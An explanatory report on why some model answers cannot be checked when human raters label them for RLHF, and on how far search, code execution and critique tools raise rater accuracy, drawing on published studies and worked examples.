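# Answers that cannot be checked when they are labeled, and the limits of tools that help raters

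## How human judgments train a model and what rater aids add

Developers train in stages the large language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model first learns to continue text from the web and from books. In a later stage, people read the model's answers and record which ones are better, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. A rater is a person who makes these judgments, or a model that makes them in a person's place.

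The method assumes that the rater can tell the better answer from the worse one. This is roughly true for many everyday questions. It is false when the answer depends on an event years away, when nobody recorded the fact, or when only a few specialists could judge the answer and none of them is available. Developers give raters guidelines and tools, called rater aids, to help them judge answers correctly. This report is about answers for which no aid can do that at labeling time, when the rater must give a verdict with whatever information and time they have.

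The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, and an engineer has to write the rule that assigns the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two research groups that in 2011 independently proposed inferring the goal from people's preferences between behaviors. Preferences suit language tasks because most people can choose between two explanations of inflation, even though nobody has a formula for a good one. Hand-written rewards also tend to contain loopholes, which a system will exploit during training.

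### From one answer to a trained model

A model gives two answers to the prompt "When did the Suez Canal open?" Answer A gives 1869, which is right. Answer B gives 1859, the year digging began, and adds a fluent paragraph about Ferdinand de Lesseps and the workers who dug the canal. A rater who is in a hurry and doesn't firmly remember the date picks B. The resulting preference label records only that B is better than A, without the date the canal opened or the rater's reason for choosing B.

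A developer needs tens of thousands of these comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected them for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so the 33,000 training prompts produced far more than 33,000 comparisons.

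From the comparisons the developer trains a reward model. This is a second language model with a different output: it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The scores have to predict which answer raters would choose, and the link between the two is a short formula:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) uses this figure to explain its own reward scale. Training on the labeled pairs adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability that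 the formula gives to each choice.

Suppose 73 of 100 raters pick answer B in the canal example. The difference in scores that best fits those votes is ln(73/27), or about 0.99, so the wrong date ends up roughly one point ahead. If the canal really had opened in 1859 and the raters had voted the same way, the result would still be 0.99, because the calculation uses only the two scores and the votes. It has no term for ground truth, meaning the fact that settles whether an answer is correct, whether or not anyone knows it yet. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) calls this a fundamental limitation of the method. The reward model learns what people approve of, and the model being trained can exploit any gap between that and what is good.

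A few wrong labels need not do much damage, however. The reward model starts out as a language model trained on a great deal of web text, and its weights may well encode the correct date. If raters favored correct answers on thousands of other history questions, the reward model could generalize from those and score 1869 above 1859 despite the wrong labels on this pair. But this requires many similar questions that raters judged correctly, and some kinds of question don't have them.

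In the last step, the developer uses the reward model to train the original model. The original model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the original model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because hard optimization against an imperfect reward model eventually raises the scores without improving the answers. They ran this step on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model replaces the raters in this step, so no one checks the answers for problems the raters missed.

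Nakano and colleagues also used a cruder method, in which their system wrote 64 answers to a question and kept the one with the highest score. Raters preferred the result to a single unselected answer 68% of the time. If fluent paragraphs with the wrong date score a point higher, either method will produce more of them.

### Asking raters for correctness

The formula has no term for truth, so any information about correctness has to come from the labels. Developers therefore have a strong reason to ask raters about correctness as well as style. People use these models to look things up, write software and make decisions, so a pleasant but false answer can be worse than no answer. A rater without instructions will judge whatever is easiest to notice, which may be tone, length or confidence.

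Developers can train models on some questions without raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, points to recent work that uses rule-based rewards in mathematics, logical reasoning and competitive programming, where a program can compare the answer with a known solution. The paper adds that this work still relies on human feedback when nobody can easily verify a response. As automatic checks take over more questions, the remaining human labels concentrate on questions that are hard to check.

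Written guidelines are the oldest rater aid. InstructGPT's labeling instructions called for helpful, truthful and harmless outputs, and defined a truthful output as one that contains accurate information and does not mislead the user. Under these instructions, a summary should not add details that are missing from its source. If a question rests on a false premise, such as that Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should refute the premise rather than say the matter is unclear.

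However, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data. For the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because "this is what we really care about." Even though helpfulness came first in training, the model became more accurate in at least one respect. On tasks such as summarization, where everything in the output should come from the input, it made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. On these tasks, raters can also check the output line by line against the source text on their screen.

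The second aid is search, where the rater looks up the claims in an answer or the answer comes with its evidence attached. WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021, is an early example of attached evidence. It used a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through Microsoft's Bing, copied passages and cited them in its answer. Raters then marked whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues did not require raters to research the facts independently, which they considered difficult and subjective, but a comparison still took about ten minutes.

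A source can support a false claim, and Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. In a separate test against answers from the discussion site Reddit, which usually lack citations, they removed the references from the model's answers and told new raters to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine. They trusted that test less, partly because checking an answer without references often takes expertise even with a search engine. When comparing answers for training, raters could record how trustworthy each source was and how well each claim was supported, but the reward model was trained only on the final verdict of better, worse or equal.

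Code execution, the third aid, applies when the answer is a program. The rater runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so they can judge it by what it does on those inputs instead of by how the code reads.

The fourth aid is critique. A second reader, now often another model, lists the flaws it finds in an answer, and the rater uses that list to judge the answer. The argument for critique is that people miss many errors on their own. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which raters with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

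### What developers disclose

It is hard to find out which of these aids the large companies use today. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell to about 40 points out of 100, from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. Part of the fall may be due to the 2025 edition replacing many indicators, but some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. The indicators cover what instructions a developer gives to the people who create its data, how it pays them and where they live, but none specifically covers which tools those people may use when they judge an answer.

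NVIDIA is an exception because it published the data and the rater guidelines together. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions produced the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers and rated one anywhere from "slightly better" to "much better" than the other. They also scored each answer from one to five for correctness and completeness, and ticked boxes for wrong, missing or outdated information.

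Raters could use a public search engine and sources without a paywall. Wang and colleagues prohibited language-model tools, which ruled out model-written critiques. The guidelines contain nothing about running code, although nearly 8,900 of the comparisons concern programming. NVIDIA had people with work experience in software engineering judge those comparisons, on criteria that included whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style.

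The list of questions that raters had to skip matters more for hard-to-check answers. It includes any task that needs information from after July 2024, and any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. Skipping these keeps many doubtful labels out of the data, but a reward model trained only on this dataset has no direct examples of such requests and has to score them by extrapolating from other subjects. For the remaining questions that have no definite answer, raters should, under the guidelines, generally prefer the response that addresses the uncertainty. This is sensible advice that a rater can follow without knowing the truth.

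It is harder to establish whether raters actually judge by correctness. Wang and colleagues searched raters' short written justifications and found words related to correctness in 49% of them, and in 62% of those for science and engineering questions. Words about length or detail appeared in 31%. For the preceding dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that a language model found stylistic factors in only 5.9% of the justifications, and interprets this as a sign that guidance to focus on substance worked. This evidence is weak because a justification records what a rater chose to write after reading guidelines about what ought to count, and a rater swayed by polished prose may not have noticed it.

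Agreement among raters does not show that their judgments are correct. HelpSteer3's raters agree closely, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1) of 0.89. But Wang and colleagues calculated this after keeping only the three most similar judgments for each pair of responses and discarding pairs with large remaining disagreement. If four raters believe that the canal opened in 1859 and a fifth knows the correct year, that filter can drop the fifth rater's judgment.

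### A date, a function and a prognosis

How much the aids help varies widely from question to question. A rater with a search engine can check a canal's opening date in under a minute. If the prompt asks for a function that recognizes leap years, the rater can run it on 1900 and 2000. If the function tests only for divisibility by four, the rater will see it wrongly identify 1900 as a leap year.

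Suppose a 52-year-old with early arthritis in one knee asks whether the joint will need replacing within ten years. One answer is "probably yes," the other is "probably no," and both are well explained. A search can find average rates for similar patients, and a critique might catch a misread study, but no program or source can show what will happen to this knee. A rater working under NVIDIA's guidelines would probably flag the question as medical advice and skip it. A rater without such a rule has to choose one of the two answers before the outcome is known.

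## What makes an answer uncheckable when it is labeled

The rater has to give a verdict on the knee question today. In ten years it will be easy to check, because anyone with access to the patient's hospital records could look up whether a surgeon replaced the joint.

Whether an answer is checkable therefore also depends on who the rater is, which tools they may use, how much time and money they can spend, and when they must decide. An answer is checkable within those limits if the rater could follow some procedure that yields the right verdict with a stated reliability, such as 95%. For example, a rater who can't program will probably not find the fault in the leap-year function by reading it, but could find it in seconds with a button that runs the function on 1900 and a list of the real leap years. The list counts as a tool too. As the blog post *rethinking verifiability* points out, a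 checker can receive privileged information in addition to the question and the answer.

Reliability has to be defined over a group of answers that look alike to the rater, because a rater can be right about a single answer without being able to check it. A rater who always says "correct" is right about any answer that happens to be correct. Reliability also has to be judged against how well a rater could do without looking at the answers. If 95% of a model's dates are right, a rater who approves every date is 95% reliable but catches no errors.

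Developers can estimate a rater's reliability by hiding claims with known answers among the real ones. *DeepFact* (2026) describes such a test with PhD-level specialists who checked claims in AI-written research reports. The researchers created false claims by altering genuine sentences, for example by citing the wrong source or reversing cause and effect. This method works only for the kinds of question that somebody can already answer. Nobody can plant a known answer about how a knee will fare over the next ten years, although old cases with known outcomes might substitute.

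### Three causes

An answer can be uncheckable at labeling time for any of these reasons:

- The deciding event hasn't happened yet. The knee belongs here, and so does the outcome of a court case that the judges are still considering.
- Nobody recorded the fact anywhere the rater can reach. A model may state what two people agreed on the phone in 1987, when neither of them took notes.
- The evidence is within reach, but no available rater can read it. A long proof in a narrow branch of mathematics may contain everything needed to judge it, and still mean nothing to the people the developer can hire.

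A rater can check some answers about the future when labeling them. For example, the calendar rules settle that 2028 will have a February 29. An answer is uncheckable when present evidence leaves the outcome open. A newspaper column, Mint's *Shield yourself*, gives the examples of borrowers' creditworthiness and the efficacy of medical treatment, where the truth is known only long after the decision. It also mentions a 2017 model that predicted US Supreme Court decisions with over 70% accuracy after training on two centuries of rulings. That is well above guessing, but a rater who relied on the model would still mislabel up to three in ten predictions.

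A fact counts as recorded only if the rater can access the record. A pharmacy's database may list every drug a patient takes, but a rater who isn't allowed to open it can't use it. The developer could fix this by getting the patient's permission, but permission wouldn't help with a phone call that nobody wrote down, because there is no record to open.

### The accuracy ceiling

How well could a perfect judge do with the knee? Suppose the judge has gathered everything obtainable at labeling time, such as the X-ray report and the studies of similar patients, and has drawn every correct conclusion from it. Call p the probability, given all of this, that an answer is correct. The judge must say "correct" or "incorrect," and says "correct" with some probability q. Because the judge has already used all the evidence, nothing else can link the choice to the truth. The chance of a right verdict is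 therefore:

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

If p is above one half, this expression rises with q, so the best policy is to always say "correct," which is right with probability p. If p is below one half, the best policy is to always say "incorrect," which is right with probability 1 − p. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore max(p, 1 − p).

Suppose that 70 of 100 patients like this one will keep their own knee for ten years. The answer "no, it won't need replacing" then has p = 0.7, and an ideal judge who approves it is right 70% of the time. A judge who approved it at random in 70% of cases would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If a hundred ideal raters each judged a different patient like this, all of them would choose "no," and about 30 of their labels would turn out wrong. Recording the probability of 0.7 would keep the uncertainty that a yes-or-no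 label leaves out, but the developer would still have to wait for the outcomes to score it.

A tool can raise the ceiling only by bringing in new information. Suppose a scan of the joint flags 20 of the 100 patients, and 16 of those 20 will need a new knee, as will 14 of the other 80. The ideal judge now says "yes" for the flagged patients and "no" for the rest. That is right for 16 + 66 = 82 patients, so the ceiling rises from 70% to 82%.

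But new information doesn't always help. If only 9 of the 20 flagged patients will need a new knee, and 21 of the other 80, then "no" is still the better verdict for everyone. The scan has improved the probabilities, but the ideal judge gives the same verdicts and is right 11 + 59 = 70 times, as before.

If the tool is a second language model that rereads the same X-ray report and studies and adds no facts of its own, p stays at 0.7. It may still be useful, because real raters fall short of the ceiling. A rater who misread one of the studies might be right only 60% of the time, and a good critique could bring them closer to 70%. Running code often helps in the same way. An ideal judge could work out by hand what the leap-year function returns for 1900, but a human rater benefits from seeing the result.

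*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) gives an example of judges who lacked the relevant information. Language models scored the verifiability of three systems' answers about rare diseases. One system traced its claims to sources, one was a plain language model, and one had access to the text of medical guidelines. Without citation data, the judges gave the systems average scores between 4.34 and 4.59, with no significant differences, and agreed with one another slightly less than chance would predict. The paper concludes that such judging measures surface plausibility. When the judges had the citation data in a second round, the system with guideline text scored the same as the plain model, even though it had access to the same literature as the system that traced its claims.

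More skill doesn't make up for missing information either. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves this for a judge who has to estimate a model's calibration, or how closely the probabilities it states match how often it is right. The proof compares a perfectly calibrated model with a badly calibrated one when the judge sees identical questions, answers and confidence levels from both. The judge must give both the same estimate, so for at least one of them the estimate is off by at least half the difference in their calibration. With few restrictions on how miscalibrated the model may be, the worst-case error is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, however capable the judge is and however many answers it sees.

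This worst case assumes that the judge has only the questions and answers to go on. A judge that remembers when the Suez Canal opened in effect has its own true label for that question, but no judge has one for the question about the knee.

### Missing information and missing competence

The ceiling distinguishes two causes of unreliable labels. The first is missing information, which means that nothing obtainable at labeling time would settle the answer, even for an ideal judge. This happens when the answer depends on a future event or an unrecorded fact. The second is missing competence, where the available information would settle the answer but the rater can't use it, as when no rater can read the evidence.

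The two can occur together. Suppose a developer wants labels that are 95% reliable, the ceiling is 70%, and the rater achieves 60%. Better training, a specialist or a critique could close the ten-point gap between the rater and the ceiling. The remaining 25 points require either new evidence or a delayed label, assigned after the real outcome is known.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction more formally. In its fully verifiable tasks, the input alone determines the output. In its ideally verifiable tasks, some further context would let a checker confirm the answer. The remaining tasks are unverifiable because the observable input doesn't determine which outputs are acceptable. The paper stresses that a task with several acceptable outputs can still be verifiable, since a checker can accept all of them. Its unverifiable tasks depend on what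 a particular evaluator wants, but the same reasoning applies to future events. Two patients with identical records can have different knee outcomes, so no function of the records gives the right verdict for both.

Raters may call an answer unverifiable when they didn't try hard enough to check it. *DataPraxis* (2026), a paper on data-analysis tasks, guards against this in its instructions to an AI agent that checks grading criteria. The agent may label a claim "unverifiable" only if the data can't settle it, not because the agent skipped a feasible check. It must also recompute results from the data rather than rely on agreement between several attempts. Human raters could use the same rule.

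Tools help more when raters lack competence, but using them also takes some competence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out that a person using a tool must operate it correctly, interpret its output and trust that it works. The paper argues that AI-written formal proofs, which spell out every step in a language a computer can check, would probably not solve the problem. If the proof is short enough for a person to inspect, they could have checked an informal version. If it is too long, they have to trust the AI system they were trying to evaluate.

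This seems too pessimistic about long proofs. A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step mechanically, so the rater has to trust Lean but not the proof's author. The rater still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original theorem, and the paper is right that a specification can be wrong.

Developers often can't easily tell which of the two problems they have, because nobody observes the ceiling directly. If one method is 70% accurate on court decisions, a better method might reach 80% with the same documents. Some of what looks like missing information may therefore be missing competence. In the knee example, a developer could compare several specialists and models on old cases with known outcomes. If they all reach roughly the same accuracy, this suggests a ceiling, though they may all be missing the same thing.

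### Expensive, unanswerable and ambiguous questions

People often use "hard to verify" for any answer that a rater struggles with. Some of these answers can be checked, but only with a lot of work. The blog post *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) calls checking "expensive" when it takes almost as much work as producing the answer. In one of its examples, a model has to find a particular table in each of a million PDF files and copy out one number. To check a number, someone must open the file and find the table again.

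A rater with a few minutes per file can check each of these numbers. The developer can't afford to check a million files, but it could check 500 at random to get a fair estimate of the error rate, and more with a larger budget. For the knee patient, a larger budget might pay for a better scan, but it wouldn't let a rater know the outcome in advance.

Other tests are feasible but too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, an online essay about AI safety research, calls the tasks that need them "unsafe to verify." For example, a model might propose a method for controlling a superintelligent system, and the decisive test would be to build such a system. Raters can't use a test that nobody may run, so this is also a case of missing information at labeling time, though the obstacle is danger rather than time.

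Some questions have no correct answer to find. If a user asks which of two poems is more beautiful, a rater can only report a preference, and a developer can only count how many raters share it. Questions that experts settle by agreement can become checkable later. *Shield yourself* gives the example of Pluto, which lost its status as a planet when 424 astronomers voted on it in August 2006. An answer about Pluto's future status was a forecast until the vote, after which anyone could look up whether it was right.

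An answer can also be uncheckable because the question is ambiguous. "How long is the flight?" might refer to hours or miles, and the rater can't judge the answer until somebody clarifies the question. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on testing AI systems, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because the goal is clear but success is hard to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

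A developer that filters badly written questions out of its data won't reliably remove the uncheckable ones. The labeling guidelines in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) reject a task if it is ambiguous, contradicts itself or lacks critical information. These are sensible tests of whether a task is well written, but the knee question could pass all of them, because its wording is clear and it will have a definite yes or no answer.

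### How other classifications compare

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, asks which tasks are easy to train on. He proposes that the ease of training a model on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and names five properties that make it so:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a check takes a few seconds
- many checks can run at once
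- the result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- solutions can be ranked by degree, instead of only passing or failing

Most of these correspond to parts of the definition above. Speed and the ability to run many checks concern the budget, and the close link between check and quality is a form of reliability. But Wei has no separate property for when the answer becomes known. His example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a second to propose and years to test, fails on speed by his criteria, and so does an essay full of claims that somebody has to look up one by one. The two cases differ because ten fact-checkers could finish the essay sooner than one, while the diet's effects would take just as long to appear however many doctors were hired.

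Wei also observes that preparation can make checking easier. Anyone can mark a competition problem with an answer key, or a program with good test cases. But someone has to be able to write the key before the rater starts work, which is possible in the canal example but not in the knee example.

The economist Tom Cunningham starts with how online platforms decide which posts break their rules. In *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication* (2023), he calls a property internal if it depends only on the content of a message, such as whether an image contains nudity or whether a joke is funny. An external property depends on a fact outside the message, such as whether a claim is true or who really sent it. In *LLM verification* (2025), he describes human judgment as the ground truth for internal properties and says verifying them takes little effort. For external properties,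 the ground truth is in the world and verification takes a lot of effort.

This explains why raters can judge tone better than truth. If the question is whether people find a joke funny, their reactions are the evidence. The labels will still be noisy, because raters disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgments, but there is no outside fact that they could all have missed.

Cunningham's distinction doesn't separate answers that are easy to check from those that are hard to check, though. The canal's opening date is easy to check even though it is external. A written proof's soundness depends only on its text, but Cunningham himself lists human-written proofs among the things that are hard to verify. Human judgment isn't the ground truth for proofs either, since a proof with a gap is unsound even if every reader approves it.

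Economists have studied a similar problem in markets. A footnote in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and a co-author, defines search goods, such as clothes, as goods that buyers need to inspect before purchase. Buyers learn the quality of experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose buyers may not know even afterwards whether they got what they needed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a car owner who can see that the car runs again after a repair but can't tell whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment.

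A rater who can look up the answer about the canal is like someone buying clothes, who can inspect them first. The question about the knee is like wine, because waiting will reveal the answer. Waiting isn't always enough, though. The owner of a repaired car sees what happened after the repair the mechanic chose, but never sees what a cheaper repair would have done.

In the standard credence-goods case, however, the seller knows the answer. The mechanic has diagnosed the fault and may exploit the owner's ignorance, so the buyer mainly lacks the competence to judge the answer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a patient with a medical education might be able to tell whether a treatment is necessary. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This fits the idea that doctors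 recognize and refuse unnecessary operations, though doctors' families may also differ in health and income.

A language model asked about the knee has no access to the outcome either. Remedies such as warranties can give a mechanic a reason to use his knowledge honestly, but an honest answer from the model could give this patient only a probability. The analogy is closer when the provider has the missing information. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) applies the idea of credence goods to billing for language-model services, where customers can't easily verify the quantity they pay for.

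### One reply to a patient

Answers often mix several kinds of claim. Suppose a 58-year-old man asks whether he should start a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The model replies that the national guideline recommends a statin when a person's ten-year risk of heart disease is above 10%, that nothing he takes now interacts with the drug, that it will bring his cholesterol down to the target within three months, and that the improvement is worth taking a daily pill. The rater has ten minutes to check this answer, using only the man's question and a search engine.

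The rater can check the claim about the guideline by finding the document and comparing the threshold. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which describes a course on judging AI output, calls this documentary verification. Students compare health claims and their citations with publisher records and peer-reviewed studies, and look for invented references, overstatement and omitted uncertainty. A rater who can't tell the current guideline from an outdated one lacks competence, and a short instruction might fix that. But the check shows only whether the reply matches the guideline. Cunningham suggests that a model could check an infection prevention plan against the relevant protocols. That check has the same limit, because a plan can follow the protocols and still fail to prevent an infection.

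The claim about the patient's other drugs concerns a private fact. He could settle it by reading the labels in his bathroom cabinet, but he didn't mention any drugs and the rater can't ask him, so the rater lacks the information to check it. The rater can still see that the model had no basis for the claim and mark it down as unsupported, even though it may be true.

The claim about his cholesterol is a prognosis. If 70% of similar patients reach the target in three months, the ceiling is 70%, and a blood test will provide a delayed label. The reply would have been harder to check if it had promised that the drug would prevent a heart attack. If he takes the pills and stays healthy, nobody will learn whether he would have had a heart attack without them. Trials can estimate how many people the drug helps on average, but they usually can't identify which ones.

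The claim that the benefit is worth a daily pill is a value judgment. If it means the trade-off suits this patient's priorities, it is partly another private fact, and he is the person to ask. If it means anyone in his position ought to accept the trade-off, no measurement will settle it. Raters can record whether they agree, but the developer should treat those labels as opinions.

A single label for the whole reply hides these differences. Leaving aside the value judgment, if the guideline claim is certain, and the claim about interactions and the prognosis are independent, with 80% and 70% chances of being true, then the chance that everything factual in the reply is correct is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. An ideal judge who must mark the reply as fully correct or not would do little better than a coin toss, even though one of the claims takes two minutes to check.

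Comparing two replies can be easier than judging one. If the second reply differs only in misstating the guideline's threshold, the rater can choose the better one without knowing the patient's other drugs or his future cholesterol. If it differs only in predicting that he will miss the target, looking up the guideline doesn't help, and even an ideal rater has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong reply.

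## How search, code execution and critique work and where they stop

To check the statin guideline, the rater had to pick one claim out of a long reply, decide what to search for, and compare the page with the claim. Doing this by hand for every claim in every answer takes too long, so researchers have written software that does most of these steps and gives the rater the results. Similar software runs programs and writes critiques. Search works only if somebody has published the fact, running a program requires a test, and a critique helps only if the rater can confirm the flaw it describes.

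### Searching for each claim

Several fact-checking tools build on a procedure called SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. A language model carries out each step:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense without the rest of the answer.
3. Search the web for the claim, and mark it as supported or not supported by the results.

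The original version also checks whether each claim is relevant to the question.

Suppose an answer reads, "The Suez Canal opened in 1859. It spared ships the journey around Africa." The first step splits this into two claims. The second step replaces "it" with "the Suez Canal," because a search for "it spared ships the journey" would be useless. The third step finds pages that give the opening year as 1869, so the tool marks the first claim as unsupported and the second as supported. A rater who sees these results doesn't have to remember the date and is less likely to miss one wrong number in a fluent paragraph.

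Even careful checking against web pages can leave many claims unsettled. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators judged each claim against about nine web pages and still couldn't settle 29% of the claims.

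The page a rater finds also has to be correct. Niwa and colleagues accepted pages only from a list of 1,397 domains, including those of government agencies, universities, newspapers and listed companies, and left out blogs. This makes it clear who is responsible for each source, but even a government page can contain a mistake, and a rater who relies on it will label a false claim as supported.

The answers to 46% of the questions can also change over time. One such question is whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. Two raters who search a month apart can give opposite labels and both be right. Niwa and colleagues therefore attached a reference date to every label and gave that date to the models they tested.

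Checking a claim this carefully cost about $7.50. The average answer contained 11 claims, so checking one answer cost about $85. At that rate, checking both answers in every comparison would cost nearly $7 million for a set like NVIDIA's, with 40,000 comparisons.

Automatic checking is cheaper but makes its own mistakes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case where SAFE marked a claim as unsupported because it used only the short excerpts on the results page, which left out the relevant context. In another case, repetitive excerpts led it to mark as supported a claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. The researchers chose these cases to show the advantages of their own tool, so they can't be used to estimate how often SAFE fails. But their tool judged both claims correctly using a web search, so the information was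 available online and SAFE failed to use it properly.

### Who benefits from search results

Language models tend to overrate their own answers when they judge them without search. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 rated its own answers to a set of short factual questions as 81% accurate, which was too high. The bias disappeared when the judge could search.

How much a tool helps human raters depends on what it shows them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from replies by Gemini, Google's language model. More careful raters had already labeled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. Ordinary raters recruited online and working alone matched those labels 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker with a search engine.

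The team ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. It was unsure about 280 sentences, and on these it did worse than people. New groups of raters then judged these difficult sentences with different kinds of help:

- Raters who worked alone were right 69.3% of the time.
- Raters who saw the AI's search results and the passages it had quoted were right 73.3% of the time.
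- Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did not do significantly better than those who worked alone, because they tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

The best overall system scored 91.3%. It used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of raters with search evidence. In a later round, when raters had more practice, search evidence made no significant difference on the difficult sentences. Unaided raters scored 82.7% on the full set, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Some of the benefit of search may therefore have come from helping beginners with a task they could learn to do themselves.

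Search helps less when understanding the pages takes specialist knowledge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The researchers wrote or reworded the questions so that pasting them into a search engine would not turn up the answers. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time," and did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up.

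Participants with the list chose the right answer 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer without research. Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Experts had checked the correct answers, so the participants' errors came from a lack of competence rather than a lack of information.

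### Running the program

A rater can check a program by running it only if they have a test they can run now, and if passing that test means the program does what the user wants.

The faulty leap-year function will pass if the rater tries only 2023 and 2024, so somebody has to think of trying 1900. A test can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose a customer asks for a program that will make money on the stock market next year. The rater can check that it runs and that it shows a large profit on last year's prices, but not whether it will make money next year.

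Someone also has to write the tests, because most preference data, unlike a programming contest, contains only a prompt, two answers and a label. A language model can write tests for the rater, but if it misinterprets the request, its tests may contain the same error.

### How much the tools helped an AI rater

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that search and code execution improve labels. The researchers, from Apple and the University of Cambridge, had a language model act as the rater and pick the better of two answers, then measured how often it made the known correct choice. Guessing would score 50%.

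In the version with tools, the model first decides which tools would be useful for the two answers. It can use a fact-checker based on SAFE, a code interpreter that writes and runs its own tests, or a version of that interpreter for mathematics. The model then reads the results and chooses between the answers. If no tool seems useful, it uses an ordinary judge without tools.

The team made the factual pairs, called LongFact, by having a small OpenAI model answer each of 100 prompts twice and then inserting one to three errors into one of the answers. For programming, they took 310 contest problems from the APPS collection and paired a correct solution to each with a GPT-4 program that failed. The RewardMATH pairs contain a correct and an incorrect solution to each of 483 math problems.

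| Test pairs | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| LongFact | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| APPS | GPT-3.5, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| APPS | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

Search added about two points over a judge with a good prompt, a difference of two pairs out of 100. Most of the 18-point gain on the first line disappears on the second, where the judge is the same model with a more detailed prompt, known as ArenaHard. Among other things, that prompt has the judge write its own answer before judging, and the change of prompt alone raised agreement from 63% to 78%. The version with tools ended up near 80% with either judge because it fell back on the ordinary judge for only about 2% of these pairs.

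GPT-4o could probably produce many of these facts without search. One of the questions is about the design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a common subject in the kind of text such models are trained on. Writing an answer first may have been enough for the model to produce them. Search should help more with facts the judge can't produce on its own, but the experiment didn't separate the two kinds.

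Three human raters also judged the LongFact pairs. When they chose an answer, they picked the correct one 76.83% of the time. They called 18% of the pairs a tie, even though the researchers had put errors in only one answer in each pair. If they had guessed at random on those pairs, their overall accuracy would have been about 72%. The raters were not experts, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue lowered their accuracy.

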